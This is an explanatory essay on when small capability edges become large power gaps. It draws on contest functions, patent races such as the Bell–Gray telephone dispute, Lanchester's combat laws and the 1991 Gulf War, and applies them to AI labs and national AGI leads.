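# When small capability edges become large power gaps, and when they do not

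## What a capability edge is and how it can turn into power

Small differences in ability sometimes lead to very large differences in income, market share or control, and sometimes to almost none. Economists have studied this in labour markets and lawsuits, and military theorists have studied it in battles. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question about AI companies, AI systems and the countries that have the best ones. The payoff rule, meaning whatever turns ability into outcomes in a given setting, explains much of the difference.

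Two firms compete for a market worth $100 million. On an agreed measure of quality firm A scores 105 and firm B scores 100, so A is 5 percent better. If buyers divide their money in proportion to quality, A takes 105/205 of it, which is $51.2 million, and B takes $48.8 million. If every buyer picks the best product, A takes $100 million and B takes nothing. Now suppose that quality stops mattering much beyond a certain level. One common way to write this down is

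value = 1 − e^(−x)

where x is quality and e is about 2.718. Value climbs steeply while x is small and then flattens out just under 1. Put B at x = 4.0 and A at x = 4.2, which is still an edge of 5 percent, and B's product has a value of 0.9817 against 0.9850 for A's. The gap is about a third of one percent.

### Measuring the effect

The 5 percent here is the *capability edge*, the amount by which one side is better than another at a task, expressed as a ratio or a difference on a stated measure. The *power gap* is the difference in what the sides end up with or can impose on each other, such as market share, income, territory or control. *Amplification* occurs when the ratio of outcomes is much larger than the ratio of capabilities that produced it.

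Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome ratio for each 1 percent change in the capability ratio. For large gaps, it is safer to divide the logarithm of the outcome ratio by the logarithm of the capability ratio. The elasticity is 1 in the proportional market, infinite in the market where the best product takes everything, and about 0.07 in the saturating market.

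The elasticity depends on which outcome one counts, however. If the value in the saturating example is the chance that a product works, B fails 1.83 percent of the time and A fails 1.50 percent, so B fails 22 percent more often. The elasticity is about 4 when measured in failures, although A has almost no edge in successes.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote down a rule with the elasticity built in. In a contest between two sides that commit resources C1 and C2, Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took a formula from earlier work by Gordon Tullock:

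p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^m

Here p1 and p2 are the two sides' success, and m is the elasticity. With a 5 percent edge, an m of 1 gives 51.2 to 48.8, an m of 3 gives 53.7 to 46.3, an m of 10 gives 62 to 38, and an m of about 50 gives 92 to 8. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that when m is near zero, the contest is a lottery in which effort hardly matters, and when m is infinite, the stronger side is certain to win. A low m therefore describes a noisy contest, and one way to think about amplification is to ask how little luck affects the outcome.

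Hirshleifer's main point was that the ratio is only one option. Success may depend on the *difference* between the two sides instead:

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

Under the difference form with k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer used, a side with 105 units against 100 gets 55 percent. If both sides are ten times larger, at 1,050 against 1,000, the same 5 percent edge gets 88 percent. So knowing that one side is 5 percent better isn't enough without knowing whether ratios or differences count. Hirshleifer thought the difference form suited conflicts with refuges and poor information, where a beaten side keeps something.

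### Chances, shares and loops

Hirshleifer allowed p to be read as either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the outcomes can look very different. Suppose that two people apply for one job, that m is 1, and that one of them is 5 percent better. Her chance of getting the job is 51.2 percent. The *expected* gap between the two is tiny, but the *realised* gap is total, because one gets the job and the other gets nothing. If the better candidate wins, an observer who sees only the result could easily conclude that a small edge had an enormous effect, even though she was almost as likely to lose. Lopsided results are weak evidence of amplification unless they repeatedly favour the stronger side.

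The effects described so far occur once. In a *feedback loop*, a side can use its advantage to gain a larger one, so time matters. Suppose each round's outcome ratio becomes the next round's capability ratio. If the elasticity per round is 1.5, a 5 percent edge grows to only 7.6 percent after one round, but to an almost seventeenfold advantage after ten. If the elasticity is 0.8, the edge shrinks to about half of one percent after ten rounds. A modest elasticity applied repeatedly can therefore matter more than a high one applied once.

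Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, built a model around this distinction in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). It follows two economic blocs after one gets an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human labour at any task. The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The outcome depends on whether better AI, wider use and new investment reinforce one another faster than the follower catches up. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulated runs. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responds, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma drew many of the inputs at random from deliberately wide ranges, so these shares are not real-world probabilities.

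Simple loops also leave out how rivals respond. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. In their account, the richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough (a high m in Hirshleifer's formula).

### What amplifies an edge and what keeps it proportional

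Four features of a setting recur in explanations of amplification. The simplest is an *exclusive prize*, which only one side can hold, such as the single job above. Exclusive prizes belong to a wider class of *rivalrous* prizes, where what one side gets, the other loses. Seats in a parliament are rivalrous but not exclusive, because a party that comes second still gets some.

Head-to-head conflict is another. The tennis player Roger Federer said in a commencement speech that he had won almost 80 percent of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54 percent of the points (Dartmouth, 2024). His odds were about 1.17 to 1 of winning a point and about 4 to 1 of winning a match, an elasticity between 8 and 9. Tennis scoring magnifies a small edge because each match combines many points. A player with an independent 54 percent chance of winning each point would win about 60 percent of games, 75 percent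 of sets, and 86 percent of best-of-three matches. Federer's actual record is a little lower, probably because 54 percent is an average over easy and hard opponents.

Cheap copying can also turn a small edge into power. The *marginal cost of replication* is the cost of serving one more customer, or running one more copy, once the first exists. When it is close to zero, the best supplier can serve everybody. The economist Robert Frank used tax software as an example in testimony to the US Congress. In *Falling Behind* (2007), he wrote that Intuit's TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals, yet its developer earned enormously more, and the lesser programs quickly disappeared.

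Copying can enlarge an existing jump in capability, but the research group AI Impacts found it hard to see how copying could create one. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group considered the argument that AGI would arrive with a jolt because people could copy it at once, and replied that almost all software can be copied that way. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but on each one it replaces a player that was slightly worse. That fits Frank's example, in which the developer's fortunes changed completely while the typical taxpayer's software got a bit better.

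The last of the four is the *switching cost*, which is the money, time, data or habits a user loses by changing supplier. For example, people may put off moving to a better bank because they would have to rearrange their standing payments. Unlike the other three, switching costs favour whoever already has the customers. They can make an early edge last, but they can also make a newcomer's edge worthless.

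In other settings, advantages stay roughly proportional or shrink. In a *positive-sum* setting, both sides can gain at once. Frank's example is a wheat farmer, whose pay depends on how much wheat the farm produces, not on how that compares with the neighbours' harvest. Similarly, a worker on piece rates who assembles 101 widgets to a colleague's 100 earns 1 percent more.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's methods to followers through publication, copying, hiring, purchase or theft. A café with a popular new cake is the only one on its street selling it until the others work out the recipe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the same happens in AI. It says the United States had no durable lead in capability, even though it had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

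*Saturation* is the point beyond which more capability hardly improves the outcome. A household that can already stream films without a pause gets little from a faster internet connection. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar will happen to AI models. Each further increase in computing power improves performance less, so developers with small budgets should approach the performance of the largest developers. The paper's analysis covers raw computing power under a fixed training objective, so it does not show whether a lead based on better methods would also shrink.

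These features all lie outside the person or product that has the edge. In Frank's example, a salesperson's slight advantage in talent is worth little in a children's shoe shop but a great deal when the customers are the world's largest pension funds.

### Smooth progress and sudden effects

AI researchers care about this because AI seems to have several of the amplifying features. A developer can copy a finished system cheaply, AI can help to build better AI, and some of its uses are military. Researchers disagree about the combined effect of these features, including whether a laboratory's lead of a few months will widen.

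The largest power gap in this literature is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. His 2014 definition, which Sytsma quotes, describes a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring such an advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises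 the related possibility that, if progress is continuous, no single step up in capability is enough to dominate a rival who is one step behind.

Whether progress comes in jumps therefore matters. AI Impacts uses the word *discontinuity* for an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. By that standard, large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the Elo rating, a score of playing strength, of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The group found one discontinuity of four years, in 2008, and none of ten years or more.

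Yet a smooth trend can have an abrupt effect. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same chess history as an example. Engines gained about 50 Elo points a year. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent. These figures do not quite fit together, because under the standard Elo formula a 500-point change over ten years would take a player from about 81 percent to 19 percent, and the full swing would need about fifteen years. The general pattern is still right. Elo is a difference rule of Hirshleifer's kind, so the chance of winning changes fastest when the two sides are equal, and steady improvement past the human level quickly changes who wins.

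Researchers at MIT examined thousands of tasks across the US economy and found that AI's abilities were rising steadily rather than in surges, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). But Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* points out that people may adopt a technology quite suddenly once it is good enough.

AI Impacts considered a more general version of the idea, which it called payoff thresholds. For example, boats may improve a little every year until one year they can reach the next island. The group judged this a weak reason to expect a jump around AGI. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a muzzle speed of just over 500 metres per second, manufacturers would see the threshold coming and spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to cross it. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money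 would barely change. The group also doubted that the human level is such a threshold, since people differ in skill and how a machine compares with them varies by task.

The gun argument works better for economic value than for power because it compares what a weapon does with what it costs. A gun's high price does not make it less dangerous to an enemy. If only one side can afford the gun, that side's ability to defeat the other may jump even if cost-effectiveness does not. AI Impacts described its argument as theoretical and the wider dispute as open, in a text it last updated in May 2020.

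## The telephone patent of 1876: a prize only one side can hold

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from making or selling an invention for a fixed number of years, even people who came up with it independently. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received a telephone patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, who taught speech at Boston University, and a *caveat* from the electrical engineer Elisha Gray. A caveat was a notice that an inventor meant to apply for a patent soon. Bell got his patent three weeks later, and during the 1880s his company won a legal monopoly over the American telephone industry.

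The order in which Bell's and Gray's papers arrived could not decide who owned the telephone, though it may have affected how the patent office handled them. In the popular story, Bell won because his papers arrived a few hours earlier, which would be a large amplification of a small lead. But American patents went to the "first and true" inventor, whereas most countries favoured whoever filed first, as the legal historian Christopher Beauchamp (2010) explains in *Who Invented the Telephone?*. Someone who filed second could still win by proving that he had invented first. Accounts also disagree about the order, and according to a Teachinghistory.org page, also called *Who Invented the Telephone?*, Gray filed a few hours before Bell.

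Bell wasn't clearly ahead in the laboratory either. He had not yet sent an intelligible word over a wire, and Gray had not yet put his own idea into practice. But Bell had filed a patent application, while Gray had filed only a caveat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, the caveat reserved three months for Gray to submit a full application but gave him no rights.

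Gray's claim ended in a business deal. The telegraph giant Western Union had acquired telephone designs from Gray, Thomas Edison and the physicist Amos Dolbear. It had already overtaken Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago when Bell's company sued. In November 1879, before the court could rule, Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business, hand over its exchanges in 55 cities and give up its inventors' claims to have preceded Bell. In return, it got 20 percent of Bell's telephone rental income for the life of the patent. Beauchamp attributes the retreat to competition in the telegraph business, which was more important to Western Union.

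Bell's company later filed about 600 lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld its patents in 1888 by four votes to three. By then Bell's main opponent was Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who said he had built telephones in the 1860s. The three dissenters believed Drawbaugh, so with one more vote on their side Bell would have lost the patent, but Gray would have gained nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026) reports a panel at which Beauchamp said that the deciding vote did more than the patent itself to make Bell the sole recognised inventor.

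### A race without memory

Economists have several models of races for a patent, and they disagree sharply about how much a small edge is worth. The simplest treats research as waiting for a lucky draw. Firm A makes discoveries at a constant rate a and firm B at a constant rate b, so in any short interval their chances of success are in the ratio a to b. If one of them succeeds in that interval, the chance that it is A is

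a/(a + b)

The chances are the same in every interval, so this is also A's chance of winning the whole race. If A is 10 percent faster, its chance is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent. This is Hirshleifer's ratio formula with m = 1. As with the two job applicants, the realised gap is total even though the expected gap is small.

The model is *memoryless*, meaning that past work makes no difference to the chance of success now. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, shows why. Suppose the chance that z units of research are not enough is e^(−z). If a firm has already done u units without success, the chance that z more will also fail is

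e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z)

The result no longer depends on u, so a firm that has failed for ten years is no closer to the discovery than one that began this morning. Vickers concluded that such models aren't really about races, because nobody can be ahead.

They also make near-ties rare. If B averages one discovery a year and A is 10 percent faster, the two would succeed within a day of each other in only about one race in 350. Real inventors seem to tie more often. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, noted that independent teams often make similar advances and that much of the knowledge they build on is public. Bell and Gray had both started by trying to build a higher-capacity telegraph.

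The odds also depend on whether each firm's luck is independent of the other's, as it is in the memoryless model. If both firms face exactly the same unknown obstacles, a small lead matters a great deal. Vickers observed that the firm behind then has no chance of succeeding in the immediate future, because it would first have to cover ground that the leader has already tried.

### Why a tiny lead can be enough

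Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a small lead can matter even when each firm's success depends partly on its own luck. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. Research costs the same every day, so it loses money on average until the firm has enough experience. A firm working alone can expect a profit, but if two firms both continue until one succeeds, both can expect a loss. Each firm knows how much experience the other has, neither can work faster, and a firm that stops cannot come back.

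Suppose A starts one day before B. We can solve the game by working backwards from late in the race. At some level of experience, A will find it worthwhile to carry on to the end even if B never quits. A reaches that level a day before B could. At that point B, with slightly less experience, would still lose money on average by staying against a rival that won't leave, so B quits.

On the day before, A would lose money if B stayed forever, but A knows that B is about to quit and that the research will be profitable afterwards, so A stays. B can work this out too, and another day of research would cost it more than the small chance of a discovery is worth, so B quits that day instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so B never enters the race.

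The argument also holds if A is ahead by only an hour. Fudenberg and colleagues called this *ε-preemption*, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. It is about as extreme as amplification gets, since B would have had a nearly even chance of winning if it had stayed in. But the result depends on the prize being too small for both firms to expect a profit. With a more valuable patent, B would stay in and a one-day lead would make very little difference.

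A firm can be ahead in a patent race even when it is further from the finish. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two firms that take turns choosing how much effort to make. The firms can differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they work. A firm that is further from the finish can still make its rival give up if it wants the prize enough, because the rival expects it to outdo any reasonable effort. A firm in that position can proceed exactly as if it had no rival. An established monopolist often wants the patent more than its challenger does, because losing the race would mean losing the monopoly.

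If the starting positions are close enough, whoever moves first wins. But Vickers found that, under fairly mild conditions, the range of positions close enough for real rivalry shrinks to nothing as the time between moves gets shorter. Almost every starting position then has a predetermined winner. Vickers considered the absence of luck the least satisfactory feature of these models.

### How a follower gets back into the race

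B gives up in these models because it can never take the lead. To keep going, it needs some prospect of becoming the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues called *leapfrogging*. A chance of winning isn't enough, since B has one in their first model and still quits.

One way to allow this is to divide the research into two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. B may have less experience and still make the preliminary invention first. Its chance of winning then jumps, perhaps by enough to make A drop out. This gives B a reason to compete from behind, at least for a while. Depending on the costs and probabilities, B may still quit at the start, continue until a certain date, or continue unless A finishes the first stage early enough.

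Hidden progress can have a similar effect. In another of the 1983 models, each firm sees what its rival has done only after a delay. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, and in each period a firm can take one step for $8 million or two steps for $20 million. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides the winner if they have gone equally far. Firm A needs one more step to finish, and firm B needs two.

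If A takes the cheap single step, B can pay $20 million to catch up and get an even chance at $100 million, which is well worth it. If A expects that, it will take two steps, and B will have wasted its money. But if B is going to quit to avoid that loss, A would rather save money and take one step. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. With these numbers, A takes the cheap step 40 percent of the time and B quits 76 percent of the time.

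B is therefore back in the race, but only just. It wins a little under 5 percent of the time and its expected profit is zero, while A can expect $80 million. If they had been level with one step each to go, each could have expected $30 million. A follower two or more steps behind quits immediately, however valuable the patent is. And if the delay in seeing a rival's work is half as long, the follower has to be twice as close before it will fight. As the delay approaches zero, the model goes back to pre-emption by an arbitrarily small lead. (Rival AI laboratories also see each other's work imperfectly, which matters for a later section.)

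Luck at every stage weakens the result further. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), both sides keep trying, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found much the same pattern in a two-stage race.

Vickers had already worked out an example in his thesis, in which the leader needs one more stage to win the race and the follower needs two. The leader has a 60 percent chance of completing the next stage first. If the follower completes it first, they are level and each has an even chance, so the leader wins about 80 percent of the time.

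Most of the leader's advantage comes from the head start itself. If both firms worked at the same constant rate, the leader would win 75 percent of the time. The follower's discouragement adds only about five percentage points, whereas under pre-emption it decides the outcome. Discouragement has a larger effect in Vickers's tug-of-war model, where the winner is the first to get a set number of stages ahead. There, a firm that leads by n stages has a 2^n/(1 + 2^n) chance of completing the next stage first, which is two thirds for a lead of one stage and eight ninths for a lead of three. If effort did not change with the lead, the chance would always be one half.

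The telephone doesn't fit pre-emption very well. In Beauchamp's account, Gray dropped out because he was concentrating on his telegraph schemes, not because he saw that Bell was slightly ahead. Western Union's exit in 1879 looks more like pre-emption, since a powerful rival gave up before the end, but Western Union was already selling telephone service and the dispute was about legal rights. It also left with a fifth of the rental income, which shows that even when only one side can hold a prize, the holder can pay the other side to leave.

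### Scope and duration

When only one side can hold a prize, the winner gets all of it and the loser gets nothing. This exclusivity doesn't make the better side much more likely to win, as the memoryless race shows, and it doesn't determine how much the prize is worth. The prize's value depends partly on whether rivals can achieve the same thing in another way, which American courts made almost impossible for the telephone.

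Bell's patent described a simple electromagnetic device, but its broad fifth claim covered the method of sending "vocal or other sounds" by a current that varies like the sound waves. In 1881 a federal judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered a "new art" and that his rights weren't confined to any particular machine. Dolbear tried to avoid the patent with a receiver that used the attraction between two electrically charged plates instead of a magnet, but he lost in 1883. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the broad reading in 1888.

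This mattered because Bell's original instrument was no longer the best. Beauchamp writes that improved transmitters by Edison, Emile Berliner and Francis Blake were indispensable in making the telephone commercially viable. Under the 1881 ruling, Bell's patent covered those too, so a rival with a better telephone still couldn't sell it without Bell's permission. The patent could therefore cancel a capability edge as well as magnify one. Other countries read the claim more narrowly, and a leading British electrical journal called the broad version "a preposterous proposition".

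The other limit was time, since Bell's two main patents each ran for 17 years and expired in March 1893 and January 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market, many of them in towns that Bell had passed over. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* gives the Bell System 89 percent of the country's 266,000 telephones on 1 January 1894 and 50 percent of 6.1 million on 1 January 1908. Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation. *The Competitive Years* puts Bell's share even lower, at about 39 percent a little over ten years after expiry, with 1,278,000 customers against more than 2 million for the independents. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and may differ in which companies they count as part of Bell.

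Bell still grew, since half of 6.1 million is about 13 times as many telephones as it had in 1894. But it could no longer keep others out of a market that had grown 23-fold, and its years of exclusivity had covered only the small early part of that market. Some of the growth would probably have come without competition as the technology improved. AT&T, by then Bell's parent company, argued in 1909 that competition had made no difference, because revenue per telephone had fallen and telephone use had grown about equally in cities with and without a rival company. Purple Motes objects that this comparison leaves out all the places that had no telephones in 1894, where much of the competition took place.

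The sociologist Claude Fischer told the 2026 panel that AT&T had brought Bell's share back up from one half to 80 or 90 percent by the 1920s. It did so by suing competitors and their customers, lobbying (which included bribing local officials) and quietly buying up rivals. When its patent protection ended in 1894, it also still had all the long-distance lines, a large manufacturing business and millions of dollars' worth of installed equipment.

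## Battles between nearly equal forces: when small advantages accumulate

A battle consists of many smaller exchanges, unlike a patent race, which ends with a single discovery. Every loss leaves a side with fewer people for the next exchange. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote down equations for this process. We can use them to work out how a 10 percent edge could leave one army with over 40 percent of its fighters and the other with none, and how easily that result disappears.

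### Lanchester's two laws

Let A and B be the numbers of fighters that two armies still have. Each of A's fighters puts enemies out of action at a rate α, and each of B's does so at a rate β. On open ground with long-range weapons, everyone can shoot at once, so each army loses fighters at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The left-hand sides are the rates at which A and B change over time. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

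αA dA = βB dB

This means that αA² and βB² always fall by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes:

αA² − βB² = constant

This is the *square law*. Suppose that A has 110 fighters and B has 100 equally good ones. The difference between the squares is 12,100 − 10,000 = 2,100 at the start, so it is still 2,100 when B has nobody left. A then has √2,100 fighters, or about 46.

The edge grows through a feedback loop, because each enemy A eliminates leaves fewer people shooting back. A loses about 42 fighters while eliminating the first 50 enemies, but only 22 while eliminating the last 50.

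Lanchester's *linear law* describes older kinds of combat, in which people fight one on one. If n duels are going on, A loses fighters at a rate βn and B at a rate αn. The n cancels out when we divide one rate by the other, which leaves

αA − βB = constant

With 110 equal fighters against 100, both sides now lose 100, and A ends with 10. Its ten extra fighters do not reduce its losses.

These equations track averages and leave out luck. If casualties are partly random, the side with 110 fighters wins nearly nine times in ten under the square law and about three times in four under the linear law.

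If both armies instead have 100 fighters, but A's are 10 percent more effective (α = 1.1β), A finishes with √(100² − 100²/1.1) fighters under the square law, or about 30. Under the linear law, it finishes with about 9. So on open ground, having 10 percent more fighters helps more than having fighters who shoot 10 percent better.

An extra fighter both shoots at the enemy and gives the enemy one more person to put out of action. Doubling an army's numbers therefore doubles both its fire and the losses it can absorb, which makes it four times as strong, whereas doubling each fighter's rate of fire only doubles the army's fire. An army with half the enemy's numbers needs fighters who are four times as effective to match it.

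"Quality" has a narrow meaning here, though. If it improves both attack and protection, it counts squared, just as numbers do. For example, if A's fighters are 10 percent better shots and also 10 percent harder to hit, about 42 of the 100 survive, the same proportion as 46 out of 110.

### When the square law stops working

A ends with 46 survivors only if B fights to the last person. If B retreats after losing 30, it keeps 70 fighters and A has 84. A's edge has grown from 10 percent to about 20 percent, which is far short of total victory. If 14 fresh fighters then join B, the two sides are equal.

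Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose two armies each have 100 equally effective fighters, but B's arrive in two groups of 50, the second after A has destroyed the first. A has about 87 fighters left after the first fight and 71 after the second, because it outnumbers B in each.

The square law also requires that everyone can fire on everyone, which isn't possible in narrow terrain. If a mountain pass has room for only ten fighters from each side, the others have to wait. Both sides then lose people at the same rate however many are waiting, so the linear law applies and A finishes with 10 of its 110 fighters. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes similar animal fights, where the larger group's spare members stay at the edge until an opponent becomes free. In the pass, an army with half the enemy's numbers needs fighters who are only twice as effective, so narrow ground favours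 a few strong fighters.

Large groups may have trouble using their numbers even in the open. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a 2026 study, reviewed research on animal groups and found that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys were an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and spread-out groups were less likely to win.

### Knights, swordsmen and ants

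In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested the effect of terrain directly. They started with the strategy video game Age of Empires II, where they could repeat the same battle many times and change only the map or the numbers. They set nine Teutonic Knights, a strong type of soldier, against varying numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen.

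On a featureless map, nine Knights could beat up to about 50 Swordsmen, but larger groups surrounded and overwhelmed them. On a map where water funnelled the attackers, the Knights beat as many as 70, according to *Ant warfare* (2023), the researchers' account for general readers.

The square law gives a rough idea of how big that change was. If nine Knights are an even match for 50 Swordsmen in the open, each Knight must be about 31 times as effective as a Swordsman, because 9² × 31 is roughly 50². In a pure series of duels, nine such Knights could hold off nearly 280. The water therefore moved the battle only part of the way from one law to the other. (The estimate is crude, since swordsmen have to stand next to an enemy to hit him and can't all do so even on an empty map.)

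The researchers then repeated the comparison with live ants. They put 20 Australian meat ants into plastic containers with Argentine ants, an invasive species that lives in enormous colonies. Some containers had bare floors, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. ZME Science reports that the number of Argentine ants ranged from 5 to 200 and that a meat ant has nearly 40 times the mass of an Argentine ant.

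More meat ants died when they faced more opponents, and fewer died in the containers with wooden strips. But the meat ants won every battle, usually killing all their opponents within a day, so the evidence that terrain can reverse a result comes only from the game. The researchers think the effect of terrain may help explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed ground, where there is less undergrowth and debris, though they say there could be many other reasons.

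### How well the laws fit real battles

The best-known success is *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954), which applied the square law to the American capture of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel added a term for the rate at which American troops entered the fighting, because they didn't all land at once. The equations fit the record well. Researchers later revised some of the figures, and *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* found that the equations also fit the new figures closely.

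Iwo Jima suited the square law unusually well because the Japanese garrison could neither leave nor receive reinforcements. Engel tested only the square law, and another law might have fit just as well.

Later researchers had daily records of two much larger battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the tank battle at Kursk in the Soviet Union in 1943. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fit. A *logarithmic law* fit better. Under that law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, as they might if a larger army mainly offers more targets. If both armies lose the same percentage every day, one that starts 10 percent larger stays 10 percent larger.

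Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, compared the square, linear and logarithmic laws on both battles. None fit particularly well, and none was consistently better. With the right coefficients, all three gave about the same result. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the forces fighting at Kursk each day, the linear law explained 62 percent of the variation, the logarithmic law 54 percent and the square law 29 percent.

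Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Korean War's Inchon–Seoul campaign and similarly found that no single version with constant coefficients fit the data. *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019), from the Dupuy Institute, the organisation behind the Ardennes and Kursk databases, reports that the tests on those databases "failed."

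These tests suggest that troop numbers predict losses poorly, but they are weaker evidence against the feedback loop. In a campaign lasting weeks, units arrive, rest and withdraw, and much of each army is out of the enemy's range on any given day. A feedback loop could therefore decide a one-hour fight between two tank companies without showing up in the daily totals for whole armies. Still, the tests give no reason to expect a 10 percent edge in numbers to win a campaign outright.

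### The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition of about 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. It lost 240 of them, or fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculated that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, which people had regarded as a model of a one-sided victory. The best prewar published forecast of coalition losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten.

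The coalition was larger overall, but that doesn't explain its one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War, because in several important battles the numbers were roughly even or favoured the Iraqis. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade made a frontal attack on an Iraqi brigade of about the same size and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes with no American casualties.

The usual explanation is technology. American M1A1 tanks had thermal sights that worked at night and through sandstorms, and their guns could destroy a tank 3,000 metres away. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky and had bombed the Iraqis for almost six weeks before the main ground attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) credits the bombing with destroying Iraq's command system and closing its bridges and supply routes. War on the Rocks treats the sustained air attack on the Iraqi army as the most decisive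 use of airpower in the war.

Biddle accepted that the technology was essential but argued that it couldn't have produced this result alone. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The US Marines, who mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army. In mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1s usually lost to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-type tanks.

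Biddle argued that poor Iraqi skill couldn't fully explain the low losses either. Other armies, including Israel's opponents in 1967, had been about as badly outclassed and had still inflicted losses at ten times the rate. He therefore proposed that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis made many mistakes, and new weapons made such mistakes far more damaging than before.

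Two of these mistakes were especially damaging at 73 Easting, a battle in the desert on 26 February 1991. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed attackers where to aim from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through them. The Iraqi scouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews were used to sheltering away from their vehicles, and some took the first explosions for another air raid. In one part of the battlefield, about 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

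In Lanchester's terms, B's losses mounted while β was close to zero. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

### Refighting 73 Easting

Researchers had reconstructed the battle in enough detail that Biddle could rerun it in a computer simulation called Janus, changing one thing at a time. The first row of the table shows the simulation of the battle as it was fought.

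| American advantages | Iraqi defence | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Badly dug in, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Well dug in, no warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Badly dug in, warned | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Well dug in, warned | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Badly dug in, warned | 39 |
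| Air supremacy only | Badly dug in, no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Badly dug in, no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a strung-out formation | Badly dug in, no warning | more than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi mistake alone hardly helped, because the other still gave the Americans a way to win. Correcting both raised American losses about 25-fold and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. Thermal sights are useful at long range only if there is something to see, and a properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander spots a target. In the sandstorm, commanders could spot targets only at short range, where both sides could see. Iraqi crews had left their vehicles because of enemy air supremacy, but those who got a warning could climb back in before the Americans arrived.

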